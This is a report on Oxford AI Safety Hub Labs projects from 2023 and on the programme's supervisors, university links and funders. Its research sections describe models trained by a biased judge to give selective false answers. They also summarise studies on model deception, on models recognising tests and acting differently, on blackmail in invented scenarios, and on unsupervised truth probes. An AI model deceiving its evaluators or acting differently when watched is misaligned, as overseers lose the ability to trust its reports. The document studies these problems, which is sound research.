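The other three Labs teams from summer 2023 ran experiments on language models. Francis Rhys Ward's team found that models learned to give false answers about a subject when their evaluator was always wrong about it, and that larger models did this more selectively. Nandi Schoots's team worked out roughly what a well-known method for finding truth inside a model optimises. Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea's team found that reinforcement learning favours whichever cue a model can detect most easily, even if another cue is the right one.

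The models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about today's systems. But the questions are still open, and researchers have returned to them since 2025.

### What does a model believe?

Ward and other researchers had earlier defined deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that you don't believe yourself. To apply this to a language model, you have to decide what counts as the model's belief. Asking the model isn't enough, because a model that has learned to give false answers may also answer falsely about what it believes.

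In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues used three kinds of belief, all judged from a model's behaviour. Two of these are stated beliefs, which the model gives in answer to direct questions, and revealed beliefs, which its choices imply. In one scenario, the model helps Jeff choose a snack after his doctor has told him to eat more potassium. If it suggests a banana instead of an apple, it reveals a belief that bananas contain more potassium.

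A model has an accepted belief if it acts as though it has observed something to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the opposite. The students' models answered questions about a short passage, so the students treated the passage as the observation. They could then change the passage and see whether the answer to a question such as "Is John's car blue?" changed.

| Answer when the passage says the car is blue | Answer when the passage says it is red | What follows |
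|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model is honest |
| Yes | Yes | Its accepted belief is unclear |
| No | No | Its accepted belief is unclear |
| No | Yes | The model is lying |

The last row is like a true-or-false exam on which someone gets every question wrong. They must know the answers, because guessing would get about half of them right. But one pair of answers proves little, because a model answering at random would fall in the last row a quarter of the time.

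Even many such pairs don't settle whether the model is lying, because training may have produced a simple rule, such as reversing any statement about fruit in the passage. Whether a model following this rule disbelieves its own answers depends largely on the definition of belief.

### Are larger models more consistent?

The students argued that an agent needs fairly consistent beliefs, so they first measured consistency. They tested stated beliefs with paraphrases of the same question, and revealed beliefs with different scenarios about the same fact.

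Davinci, the largest of the original GPT-3 models, was consistent on less than 10% of the paraphrases and about half of the scenarios, which was no better than chance. Later versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions were consistent on up to 75% of the paraphrases and 80% of the scenarios. The students also tried giving the models worked examples, letting them reason step by step, and taking the most common of five answers. With this help, GPT-4 was more than 90% consistent on both tests.

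Larger models generally did better, though a version of GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on the paraphrases. The results were preliminary and came from only 10 questions and 12 facts. The students suspected that the small models hadn't learned the answers. That would also explain much of the trend, because a model that has learned what a banana contains will give the same answer however the question is worded.

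Ward, Yang and colleagues, including Louis Thomson and Patrik Bartak from the student team, later used a different measure of consistency in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024). They checked whether a model that accepted "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" also accepted that blackbirds have wings. They found no clear trend with model size, and the most coherent model was Claude Instant 1.2, a lightweight one. The link between size and consistent beliefs therefore seems to depend on how you measure consistency.

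### An evaluator that is wrong about fruit

The team's main experiment was a controlled version of the medical chatbot case, in which reviewers prefer soothing answers. The students started with MultiRC, a set of short passages with questions, and used GPT-4 to write more questions about fruit. They chose fruit partly because there are no common conspiracy theories about it, so a model's existing knowledge of it should be mostly accurate.

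They then trained two judges, both based on Meta's Llama 2 7B. The clean judge was trained on correct labels for all the answers, and the poisoned judge on wrong labels for fruit questions and correct ones for everything else. The students fine-tuned a range of models, from small versions of GPT-Neo up to GPT-3.5 Turbo, to give answers that the poisoned judge would rate as true. Some models learned by reinforcement learning, with the judge's estimate that an answer was true as the reward. Others learned to imitate answers that the judge had rated as true. The share of training questions about fruit ranged from none to all.

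The students tested the trained models on about 2,800 new questions, half of them about fruit. Larger models were better at confining their false answers to fruit, and they needed fewer fruit questions to learn to do so. GPT-3.5 scored about equally well with the poisoned judge whether fruit questions made up 25%, 50% or 75% of its training data. GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters did much better at 75% than at 25%.

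When all the training questions were about fruit, the false answers spread to other subjects. GPT-3.5 answered only 13.3% of the test questions truthfully, so even if all those true answers were about other subjects, it got at least 73% of the non-fruit questions wrong. This is less surprising given that the training included no questions the model was meant to answer truthfully.

The students partly undid the damage by putting two correctly answered questions in the prompt, neither about fruit. This raised the truthfulness of the worst-trained Llama 2 7B from 14.8% to 47.7%, but GPT-3.5's only from 13.3% to 26.6%.

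The students also asked the model "Are you sure?" and forced it to answer yes or no. GPT-3.5 trained without fruit tended to stand by true answers and withdraw false ones. After training only on fruit, it did the opposite on every subject, although they had never trained it on follow-up questions. Smaller models answered more or less at random.

### Were the false answers lies?

The evidence for this is much weaker. Hofstätter and colleagues found many cases that fitted the last row of the table, even in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but didn't count them.

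One of their published examples is also muddled. When the passage said that apples have low potassium, the students asked whether apples have high potassium, and GPT-3.5 said yes. When the passage said that apples have high potassium, they asked whether apples have low potassium, and it replied, "No, apples are not a good source of potassium." The question changed along with the passage, and the second answer is inconsistent because "No" agrees with the passage but the rest of the reply contradicts it.

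The scenarios gave mixed results too. GPT-3.5 answered that bananas are green whether they were yellow or green in the passage. It then suggested painting an apple with a child whose favourite colour was yellow, which was consistent with that answer, but it suggested a banana to an artist who wanted a splash of yellow. The students measured the false answers carefully, rebuilding their fruit test after finding that some questions closely resembled the training data. They didn't measure how often a model's accepted belief differed from its answer, so they showed that lying, as they defined it, was possible, but not how common it was.

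The poisoned judge's errors were also unusually regular. Real reviewers don't get every question about a subject wrong, so their errors would be harder for a model to learn. The basic worry is still realistic, as *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human feedback made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

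### Do larger models deceive more?

The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) took the students' results as a sign that capable models might be better at deceiving only in particular situations, such as when they know an evaluator is mistaken. Later researchers have instead mostly measured how often models deceive without being trained to satisfy a biased judge.

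In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), deception tended to fall as open models got larger, but size accounted for only about a third of the variation. The conference version, by Wu (2026), covers 16 leading models and concludes that greater capacity doesn't always reduce deception. *LH-DECEPTION* tested 11 frontier models on long tasks under a supervisor and found that deception varied between models and rose with pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a distinction like the students' on a larger scale. It compares models' statements under pressure with their beliefs, so that an honest mistake doesn't count as a lie.

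These results are compatible with the students'. A capable model is good at learning whatever its training rewards, so it should fit an evaluator more closely than a small model does, whether the evaluator is biased or good. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which used a lie detector to help decide which answers to reward, supports this prediction for good evaluators. With the most sensitive detector, the share of answers that were deceptive and went undetected fell from 34% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. The trend was noisier with less sensitive detectors.

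*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another remedy for flawed evaluators. Developers vary the quality of oversight during training and condition the model on that quality. After training, they ask for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator, hoping the model can extrapolate to one it wasn't trained with.

The students assumed in their experiment that the models lacked self-awareness, including the ability to tell when they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones distinguish tests from real use more strongly. This would complicate repeating the students' experiment today, because a current model might answer honestly in the test and differently elsewhere.

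### Finding truth without labels

In half the rows of the students' table, a model's belief remains unclear however carefully someone chooses the passages. Schoots's team studied a method of examining the model's internal vectors instead.

A probe is a small classifier that takes these vectors as input. Researchers usually train one on statements they have already labelled true or false, which they can't do when nobody knows the right answers. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies only on the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true.

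The researcher gives the model pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records a vector for each. The next step is to normalise the "yes" vectors and the "no" vectors separately, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. For each pair, the probe then produces two numbers between 0 and 1, p(x⁺) for the "yes" version and p(x⁻) for the "no" version. Training makes the average of this loss as small as possible:

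[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. A useless probe that gave 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero, so the second term favours pairs in which one number is close to 0. The table shows the loss for some invented pairs.

| Pair | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
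|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| Uncertain | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Confident the other way round | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| Inconsistent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss for the uncertain pair is about 20 times as large as for the confident one. But the loss stays the same if the probe swaps true and false, so CCS can separate the two groups without showing which is which. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) chose whichever assignment of true and false gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This scoring is generous, and it probably explains why randomly chosen probes averaged 64% instead of 50%.

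### What does the probe optimise?

It is tempting to imagine that true statements form one cluster inside the model, false statements form another, and the probe draws a boundary between them. Fry and colleagues showed that this picture is wrong. If θ is the probe's direction and φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the two vectors, the probe's verdict depends only on whether

θᵀ(φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0

Only the difference between the vectors matters, so both can lie on the same side of any boundary.

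The students also advised against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, has an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that writes the answer. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the probe on the encoder gave more confident outputs than the probe on the decoder, but it was right 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe.

The team then proposed a simpler loss that should lead to much the same probe. Measuring each vector along the probe's direction gives one number for "yes" and one for "no". Let σ_d² be the average squared difference between the two numbers, and σ_m² the average square of their sum. The Midpoint-Displacement loss is

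L = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

with λ between 0 and 1 and θ fixed at length 1. A low loss means that the two numbers in each pair are far apart and balanced around zero. The hyperparameter λ, a setting that the researcher chooses before training, decides which of these matters more.

For instance, suppose one direction gives a pair the numbers 3 and −1, and another gives it 1 and −1. The first direction has the larger difference (4, compared with 2), but its numbers add up to 2 instead of 0. If λ is 0, the losses are −16 and −4, so training selects the first direction. If λ is 0.98, the losses are 3.6 and −0.08, so training selects the second.

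The students found that the λ that best reproduced CCS was always between 0.90 and 0.99, so CCS seems to give much more weight to balance than to distance. The resulting probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to CCS probes, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, compared with less than 0.2 for three other losses of similar accuracy. CCS probes trained from different random starting points only reached 0.78 with each other. This is good evidence that the team had identified most of what CCS does.

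### Why the better version still needed labels

The students tested three models (UnifiedQA, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa) on 1,000 examples from each of five datasets. They tested UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder separately, which made 20 combinations of dataset and model.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random probes | 63.9% |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| New loss, with λ chosen to imitate CCS | 71.8% |
| Direction in which the pairs differ most | 73.1% |
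| New loss, with λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% |
| Ordinary probe trained on labels | 86.7% |

The new loss beat CCS by about 4.5 percentage points when the students chose λ for accuracy. They trained probes with many values of λ and kept the value that got the most training questions right, which required the answers to 600 questions in each dataset. Someone with those answers could train the ordinary probe and do much better. Fry and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested that a few labelled examples might be enough.

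The version that imitates CCS doesn't need true-or-false labels, only some CCS probes to copy. Its λ hardly varied, so a researcher could probably fix it at about 0.98 without using any CCS probes, but the resulting probes would be no more accurate than CCS.

Almost all of the improvement came from four of the 20 combinations. In each, the chosen λ was 0 or close to it, which makes minimising the new loss nearly the same as finding the direction in which the pairs differ most. So the labels mainly helped the team find when this older, simpler method worked better.

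In a companion post, *Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting*, the team reported that CCS often stayed fairly accurate when misleading prompts corrupted the model's own answers.

### Is it truth, or whatever stands out?

The most serious objection came a month after the paper, when Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than knowledge also satisfy the consistency condition. If the prompt mentions someone's opinion and one statement in each pair agrees with it, then agreement with that opinion differs between the two statements, just as truth does. A probe for agreement can therefore have an equally low loss. In their experiments, such methods seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent.

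Schouten and Bloem (2025) explained part of this in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, using the same sums and differences as the students. They found that the second term of the CCS loss also pushes the probe towards directions along which the model's vectors vary a lot, whatever the cause. They proposed measuring each direction's consistency relative to its usual variation. This method has an exact solution, needs no random starting point, and was about as accurate as CCS on Llama 2 7B.

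Their method also ranks the other directions, so a researcher can see when the pairs differ in more than one way. On a dataset about causes and effects, CCS usually did little better than guessing. The top-ranked direction separated pleasant events, such as "I smiled at him", from unpleasant ones, such as "I confronted him". The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. One dataset contained political statements that were either true or false and either left-leaning or right-leaning. Most methods picked out the political leaning even when the prompt asked about truth. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind. This imbalance is likely in practice, since most computer commands, for example, are harmless. No method reliably handled any of the difficulties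 they tested.

CCS has newer competitors. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It scored 91% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 63% for CCS. Canavan and colleagues tested a similar method that needs less computation, and it also performed poorly.

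The students may also have made CCS look worse than it is by using vectors from each model's last layer. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes on middle layers performed better on unfamiliar data. But a better layer wouldn't solve the problem of prominent features. CCS hasn't become a reliable lie detector, and the students' account of how it works has helped people explain why.

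### Why some cues win in training

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023), Cirstea's team studied a similar problem in fine-tuning. A training set often contains two cues that point to the same behaviour, so a model can earn full reward by using either. The team calls the cue that determines the reward the "target feature" and the one that merely accompanies it the "spurious feature".

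Extractability is how easily a classifier can detect a feature from the pretrained model's internal vectors. The students measured it by minimum description length (MDL), which is the length in bits of the message one person would have to send another, who has the same texts, to tell them which texts contain the feature. The message can be short if a classifier quickly learns to predict the feature from the model's vectors, but if it learns slowly, the sender has to spell out most of the labels. A low MDL therefore means high extractability.

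The team compared two features by dividing the MDL of the spurious one by the MDL of the target. A ratio below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to detect. Other researchers had found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning favours features that are easy to extract, and the students wanted to know whether reinforcement learning does too.

In the team's simplest experiments, a small transformer with 15 million parameters reads ten digits and writes five. In one task, it should write a rising sequence if the first and last digits of the prompt are the same, and a falling sequence otherwise. The reward is the share of the four steps between digits that go in the right direction. If the sequence should rise, the reward for 1 3 5 4 8 is 0.75, because three of the four steps go up.

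The spurious feature is the digit 2 appearing anywhere in the prompt. Its MDL is 215 bits, compared with 741 for matching ends, a ratio of 0.29. Suppose every training prompt with matching ends contains a 2, and no other training prompt does. A model that only checks for a 2 will earn full reward in training. Given 7205914836, which contains a 2 but has different ends, it will write something like 1 3 5 7 9 and earn no reward.

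The students could discourage this by adding training prompts that contained a 2 but didn't have matching ends. In an easier version of the task, the target was the digit 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2. The model then earned more than 0.9 on average when only 10% of its training prompts were corrective, but 10% was far too few when the target was matching ends.

### Film reviews and GPT-2

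In the team's main experiments, GPT-2 received the opening of a film review and had to continue it positively if the target feature was present and negatively otherwise. A second model scored the continuation. The last column of the table gives the share of corrective prompts (those with only the spurious feature) that GPT-2 small needed before it did well on new prompts of that kind.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL ratio | Share needed |
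|---|---|---|---|
| A dash at the start | An even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| A high score out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces near the start | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

With about 24,600 training prompts, the number of examples needed ranges from zero to roughly 12,300. The pattern is clear and fits the team's hypothesis, but it comes from a handful of artificial tasks.

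The 50% figure is probably misleading. At that share, three-quarters of the training prompts call for a negative continuation, so a model that always writes one can do fairly well, and it will be right about every prompt that has only the spurious feature. The students noticed that with many corrective prompts, the reward on this task fell sharply for prompts with both features. They suggested that the model had learned to be negative about everything, which would mean it never learned to count spaces.

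The results were also mixed for prompts with only the target feature, a type of prompt that never appeared in training. Increasing the number of corrective prompts clearly helped there only in the task with scores out of ten. The team left out runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, reasonably arguing that developers would discard such a model too.

The largest model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. The students didn't have the hardware to measure extractability in it, so they used the measurements from GPT-2 Small. This assumes that the same features are easy to extract in both models, which may well be true.

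The team worried that fine-tuning might produce a model that only seems to have the right goals. If "what the reviewer likes" is easier to extract than "what is true", the students' result suggests that training could favour the first unless reviewers often notice when the two differ. But both are very different from what the students tested, such as a dash at the start of a review.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a large modern model. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses a related problem but starts from a different assumption, that a spurious link is surprising given the model's pretraining and therefore stands out during training. Canavan and colleagues' tests with political statements are perhaps a closer parallel, because a prominent feature also displaced the intended one in those tests. But they used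 probes and prompts instead of reinforcement learning.

### What 12 weeks were enough for

Small models suited questions that needed many runs. Schoots's team trained about 1,500 probes to choose λ for accuracy, which was practical only because a probe is little more than a list of numbers. Cirstea's team had to fine-tune a new model for each task and each share of corrective prompts. In return for this work, the students knew exactly which features were in the data, which is rarely true of a commercial chatbot's data.

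The students' analysis of the probe depended least on the models studied and carried over best to later work. The probe's output depends on the difference between two vectors, whatever the model's size, so Schouten and Bloem could build on the analysis two years later with a newer model. Cirstea's team showed that reinforcement learning can favour easy features, but not how strongly it does so in large systems. GPT-2 Large has about one five-hundredth as many parameters as the largest Llama model in the lie-detector study.

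Ward's team had access to the strongest models and chose the hardest question. Within 12 weeks, it showed that a biased evaluator can teach a model to give false answers selectively and devised a sensible test for whether the model accepts those answers. The students would have needed to run that test on several hundred questions, with fixed wording, to find out how often the models were lying.

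## Who supervised, housed and paid for the work?

Doctoral students and outside researchers supervised the 2023 Labs teams, and probably none of the five supervisors was an Oxford professor. OAISI has used university rooms and has had a DPhil student on its committee, but the university doesn't run it. Most of the known funding came from Open Philanthropy, which later gave the university a much larger sum.

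### The five supervisors of 2023

*Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023* lists the supervisors but not where they worked, though other sources give a fairly good idea.

| Supervisor | Team's subject | Likely post in summer 2023 | At Oxford then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joar Skalse | Reward functions | DPhil student | Yes |
| Lewis Hammond | Collusion | DPhil student, also working at the Cooperative AI Foundation | Yes |
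| Francis Rhys Ward | Deception | PhD student at Imperial College London | No |
| Nandi Schoots | Finding truth without labels | PhD student in London | No |
| Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea | Cues in fine-tuning | Independent researcher | No |

Hammond's post is better documented than Skalse's. In a biography for the Foresight Institute, Hammond named Michael Wooldridge, Alessandro Abate and Julian Gutierrez as supervisors at Oxford. The biography is undated, but Hammond was also an affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute when it was written, so it is from before April 2024. Skalse listed both AI Safety Hub and the University of Oxford as affiliations on the paper by Subramani and colleagues. Skalse was most likely a doctoral student, though the paper doesn't establish this.

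Schoots came to Oxford later. Future of Life Institute's *Nandi Schoots* describes her as an Oxford postdoc advised by Abate and a former member of a research group at King's College London and Imperial. In Foresight Institute's *Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea*, Cirstea self-describes as an independent researcher interested in automating alignment research. Neither page is dated, but Cirstea's description fits the 2023 paper, on which Cirstea gave no university.

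Abate is the closest to a common link, having supervised Hammond, written a paper with Skalse and later advised Schoots. But there is no sign that Abate or the Computer Science department was involved in Labs. The organisers probably found supervisors by asking people they knew, some of whom happened to be doing doctorates at Oxford.

Affiliations on the papers are a poor guide to who was responsible for the work. Charlie Griffin, who helped two of the teams, gave Oxford as an affiliation on one paper and only AI Safety Hub Labs on the other, by Cruz and colleagues. Cruz and colleagues thanked the Labs organisers but no department.

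This arrangement disadvantaged the students, because a doctoral student can't offer a DPhil place or give credit towards a degree, and a reference from one carries less weight than a professor's. The Future Impact Group (FIG) has also relied mostly on people outside the university. The project leads it lists include Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project.

### Borrowed rooms and rented desks

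OAISI held its Thursday project evenings in the Computer Science department. This was probably easy to arrange, since three of the five committee members it listed in spring 2025 were studying computer science, two of them jointly with philosophy. One of the three was Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, whose doctoral research is on how agents come to pursue goals in reinforcement learning. Lending a room did not in itself make the department responsible for the students' work.

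OAISI has also rented space in a shared office in Oxford. Open Philanthropy paid the access fees but did not name the building. It was probably Trajan House, where OAISI held drop-in sessions in 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism has had its offices there, so students who went to the sessions for help with an application may well have met people from EA organisations.

### A university course in October 2025

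The clearest overlap between OAISI and the university's own teaching is *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), a five-day course in the first week of Michaelmas term. Farrugia-Roberts was one of its three teaching assistants.

The lecturer was Fazl Barez. He had recently joined the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a university research group, to lead its work on AI safety and interpretability, according to the group's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025). Another teaching assistant, James Oldfield, was an AIGI affiliate. Two of the four guest lecturers also had AIGI posts. Robert Trager was its director, and Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind was a visiting fellow. The other two guest lecturers were Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

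Any Oxford student could attend the three hours of lectures each morning from Monday to Thursday and the guest talks on Friday. The three-hour afternoon practical classes were only for doctoral students in AIMS, the university's training centre for autonomous and intelligent machines.

| Day | Lecture | Practical class |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The alignment problem, including systems that hide their aims or their abilities | Agents in small grid worlds that exploit loopholes or learn the wrong goal |
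| Tuesday | Training methods, tests and scalable oversight | RLHF, and training with feedback based on written principles |
| Wednesday | Interpretability and monitoring | Activation patching in a large language model |
| Thursday | Governance, economic effects and security | A policy exercise |

Activation patching is the record-and-swap test from the fourth day of ARBOx. To pass, the AIMS students had to take part in the practicals and write a 1,500-word report, due the following Monday, on one way alignment can fail.

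The morning lectures came to 12 hours, the same as OAISI's six-week fellowship, but Barez expected students to be comfortable with probability, optimisation and machine learning, and to be able to train a simple neural network. A historian without this background could have attended but soon been lost, whereas OAISI's fellowship would have taught them from the beginning. A chemist with the right mathematics might have had their own lectures at ten in the morning, though Barez's were recorded.

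The course made AI safety part of doctoral training at Oxford, with coursework and a pass mark, which a student society can't do, but it didn't make OAISI part of the university. Farrugia-Roberts was presumably involved as a doctoral student with the right expertise, and would have been a sensible choice even without any connection to OAISI.

### Degree projects and doctoral places

Oxford students can now do supervised safety research as part of a degree. *Oxford Witt Lab Projects*, from the Department of Computer Science, describes projects the lab offers to third- and fourth-year computer science undergraduates and to students on the MSc in Advanced Computer Science. The subjects include AI agents that attack or defend computer networks, secret communication between agents, and the limits of interpretability. Students can also propose their own projects.

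The lab promises "regular, close supervision", which sounds like more than the weekly hour that Labs gave to a whole team. Students who do the project for a degree don't have to give up a summer's wages. Past students have won a prize for the best MSc thesis and published at leading conferences. But the lab warns that it gets too many requests to answer them all, and the scheme is of little use to a philosopher or a first-year.

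This route also has personal links to Labs. Christian Schroeder de Witt, who heads the lab, co-wrote a paper with Hammond and others on secret collusion among AI agents, and the lab recommends Hammond's report on multi-agent risks. A student who liked the 2023 collusion project would find similar questions and an academic supervisor at the lab.

For doctoral students, the main new route is the Technical AI Governance programme, which AIGI launched with the Department of Engineering Science in March 2025. AIGI planned to support four to eight DPhil students a year. It wanted people with a strong background in engineering or computer science who also understood the social, legal and ethical effects of AI. It welcomed a new group that autumn, according to its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter*.

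In *Vacancies*, the research group TSG Lab calls the programme one of the few ways to get full funding for this kind of research at Oxford, and particularly recommends it to overseas students worried about fees. The group admits students through three of Oxford's doctoral programmes and also offers undergraduate projects, dissertations, internships and reading groups. The reading groups are much like what OAISI does, but with an academic in charge.

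At least one lab had tried something closer to the Labs model. The Torr Vision Group, a computer vision and machine learning lab at Oxford, advertised paid AI safety placements with BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk. Each intern would have worked closely with a member of the lab and received some research training. The application deadline was Monday 14 February, which fits 2022, when students were just starting the OxAI Safety Hub. But the advertisement also said applicants would get a reply by 30 February, which does not exist, so its dates may not be reliable.

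A July 2026 paper gives some idea of what departmental support adds. Desiree Cho, a DPhil student, led a team that included Professor Nigel Shadbolt, another Oxford doctoral student, a researcher from the Oxford Internet Institute and two people from an outside group, Geodesic Research. They tested whether a model keeps good principles better if it learns them earlier, according to the Oxford Department of Computer Science's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*.

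Developers usually teach a model how to behave near the end of training, and later training can weaken that behaviour. Cho's team instead started earlier, in midtraining, after the model had learned from most of its general text but before it became an assistant. They used material based on Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its models should behave. They tested the model straight after midtraining, again after training on examples of good answers, and again after further training on unrelated, harmless tasks.

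The model did better than a control model on several safety tests, including questions unlike those in its training, and was less likely to use blackmail in invented scenarios. It lost some of this advantage when it came under pressure or had to choose between conflicting values. Including the material seemed to matter more than how it was organised.

Cho led the research with senior academics among the co-authors, while Skalse, probably also a doctoral student, was the senior person on a team of beginners in 2023. Labs was for people who might want a doctoral place. The departmental arrangement is safer for a long and expensive project, but it is mostly for people who already have a place.

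### The known grants

The Long-Term Future Fund made the first grant in the table, and Open Philanthropy made all the others. Some of the notices are undated, so the dates for those grants are approximate.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Julia Karbing | $60,000 | Paid research internships for Oxford students | Bergal and colleagues |
| September 2022 | AI Safety Hub | $203,959 in two grants | Start-up costs and contractors | Open Philanthropy |
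| Probably October 2022 | Catherine Brewer | £10,540 | The OxAI Safety Hub | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably November 2022 | AI Safety Hub | £37,359 | Labs | Open Philanthropy |
| Unknown | FIG | $219,133 | Mentored research on AI safety, AI policy and other subjects | Good Ventures |
| From January 2025 | OAISI | £23,575 in two grants | Access to a shared office | Good Ventures |

The amount for Labs may contain a mistake. Open Philanthropy converted £37,359 to $47,359, exactly 10,000 more, which implies a rate of about $1.27 to the pound. The pound was worth less than that in November 2022, so either one figure is wrong or the grant was made later.

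Open Philanthropy originally reported a single office grant of £14,500 and updated the total in September 2025, so the second grant must have been £9,075. The exchange rate also fits summer 2025.

The grants in the table add up to about $573,000, using the funders' own conversions, and Open Philanthropy gave about 90% of that. Its true share was probably a little higher, because it also provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. Karbing, who directed AI Safety Hub, was a Century Fellow too, on an Open Philanthropy fellowship for people early in their careers.

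The list is almost certainly incomplete. OAISI's two grants were for office fees, but it has also paid facilitators, provided free lunches and accommodation at ARBOx, and had a programme manager. It isn't clear who funded these. There also seems to be no public notice of any grant to OAISI in 2026.

The university has received far more than OAISI. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of £4,251,555 over four years from Open Philanthropy for the Technical AI Governance programme. That is about 180 times the office money for OAISI, and more than nine times all the grants in the table combined. Different costs help explain the gap, since the university has to pay for postdocs, visiting academics and years of doctoral study, while OAISI mostly needs desks, food and a few people's time. But Open Philanthropy wouldn't have spent its money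 this way if it had only wanted to recruit undergraduates cheaply.

### What it means to depend on one funder

Participants in the 2023 Labs round were unpaid, which the organisers attributed to "funding constraints". Dividing the whole £37,359 grant among the 22 participants would have given each about £1,700, or £140 a week. Paying each of them the £11,000 that LASR later paid would have cost £242,000. Open Philanthropy had given AI Safety Hub more than the £37,359 in total, but the earlier money was for setting up the organisation and hiring contractors.

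The organisers had few other funders to ask. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a major EA donor, had collapsed in November 2022. By 3 July 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had $992,871 in reserve and had been spending about $1 million a month, according to Bergal and colleagues. It had put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its standard. The same fund had paid for Oxford students' internships a year before.

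People with other support find it easier to take part in a programme that can't pay them. Griffin had received $35,000 from the fund in January 2023 for eight months of alignment work, including helping academics. That grant would have covered most or all of the summer in which Griffin worked with two unpaid teams. The fund had also given Felix Hofstätter, from the deception team, $25,383 for six months' research starting around the end of 2022. A capable student who hadn't yet met anyone in the field was much less likely to have such a grant.

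A main funder's priorities also affect which projects exist. If Open Philanthropy turned down a student group's application, the next funder the group tried might have got nearly half its own money from Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund was trying to become more independent partly for this reason, though for six months it relied on Open Philanthropy to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors.

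The funder, Coefficient Giving, has made part of this argument itself in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. It says that new donors could support work that Good Ventures, its largest partner, isn't well placed to pay for. It claims that it can typically offer them projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next things Good Ventures would fund. Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit donors, so it had a reason to make these projects sound attractive, but it still admitted that good proposals go without money for reasons other than their quality.

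University researchers have more sources of funding. OpenAI gave a grant for Constantin Venhoff's doctoral research (Oxford Department of Engineering Science, 2024). The department's *Oxford researchers secure major international funding for AI safety and cybersecurity* describes awards to Adel Bibi from a European Union programme and a Saudi university. Schroeder de Witt has a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, according to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship*.

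Coefficient Giving also funds these researchers. The Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* reports the funder's grant for work on making language models harder to manipulate. Gal's research group could probably survive a rejected application, but OAISI might lose its office. More funders wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, because an AI company that pays for safety research has a stake in what the researchers find.

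### Does EA money shape what students think?

Critics of effective altruism say that its donors spend generously to attract promising students and steer them towards the movement's priorities. The most detailed Oxford version of this criticism is *The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me* (Cherwell, 2024), which the student newspaper also ran in its print edition of 19 October.

In 2022, while still at school, the writer attended Leaf, a ten-day EA summer school at an Oxford college. It cost the organisers more than £2,000 per participant and included restaurant meals, bowling and escape rooms. In one-hour sessions, the students learned to compare problems by how much suffering they could prevent. The writer thought the discussion was heading towards the conclusion that the risk of extinction should come before global poverty and climate change. About a month after first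 encountering EA, the writer was at a conference in Berlin, where people cheerfully agreed that the movement was a bit like a cult.

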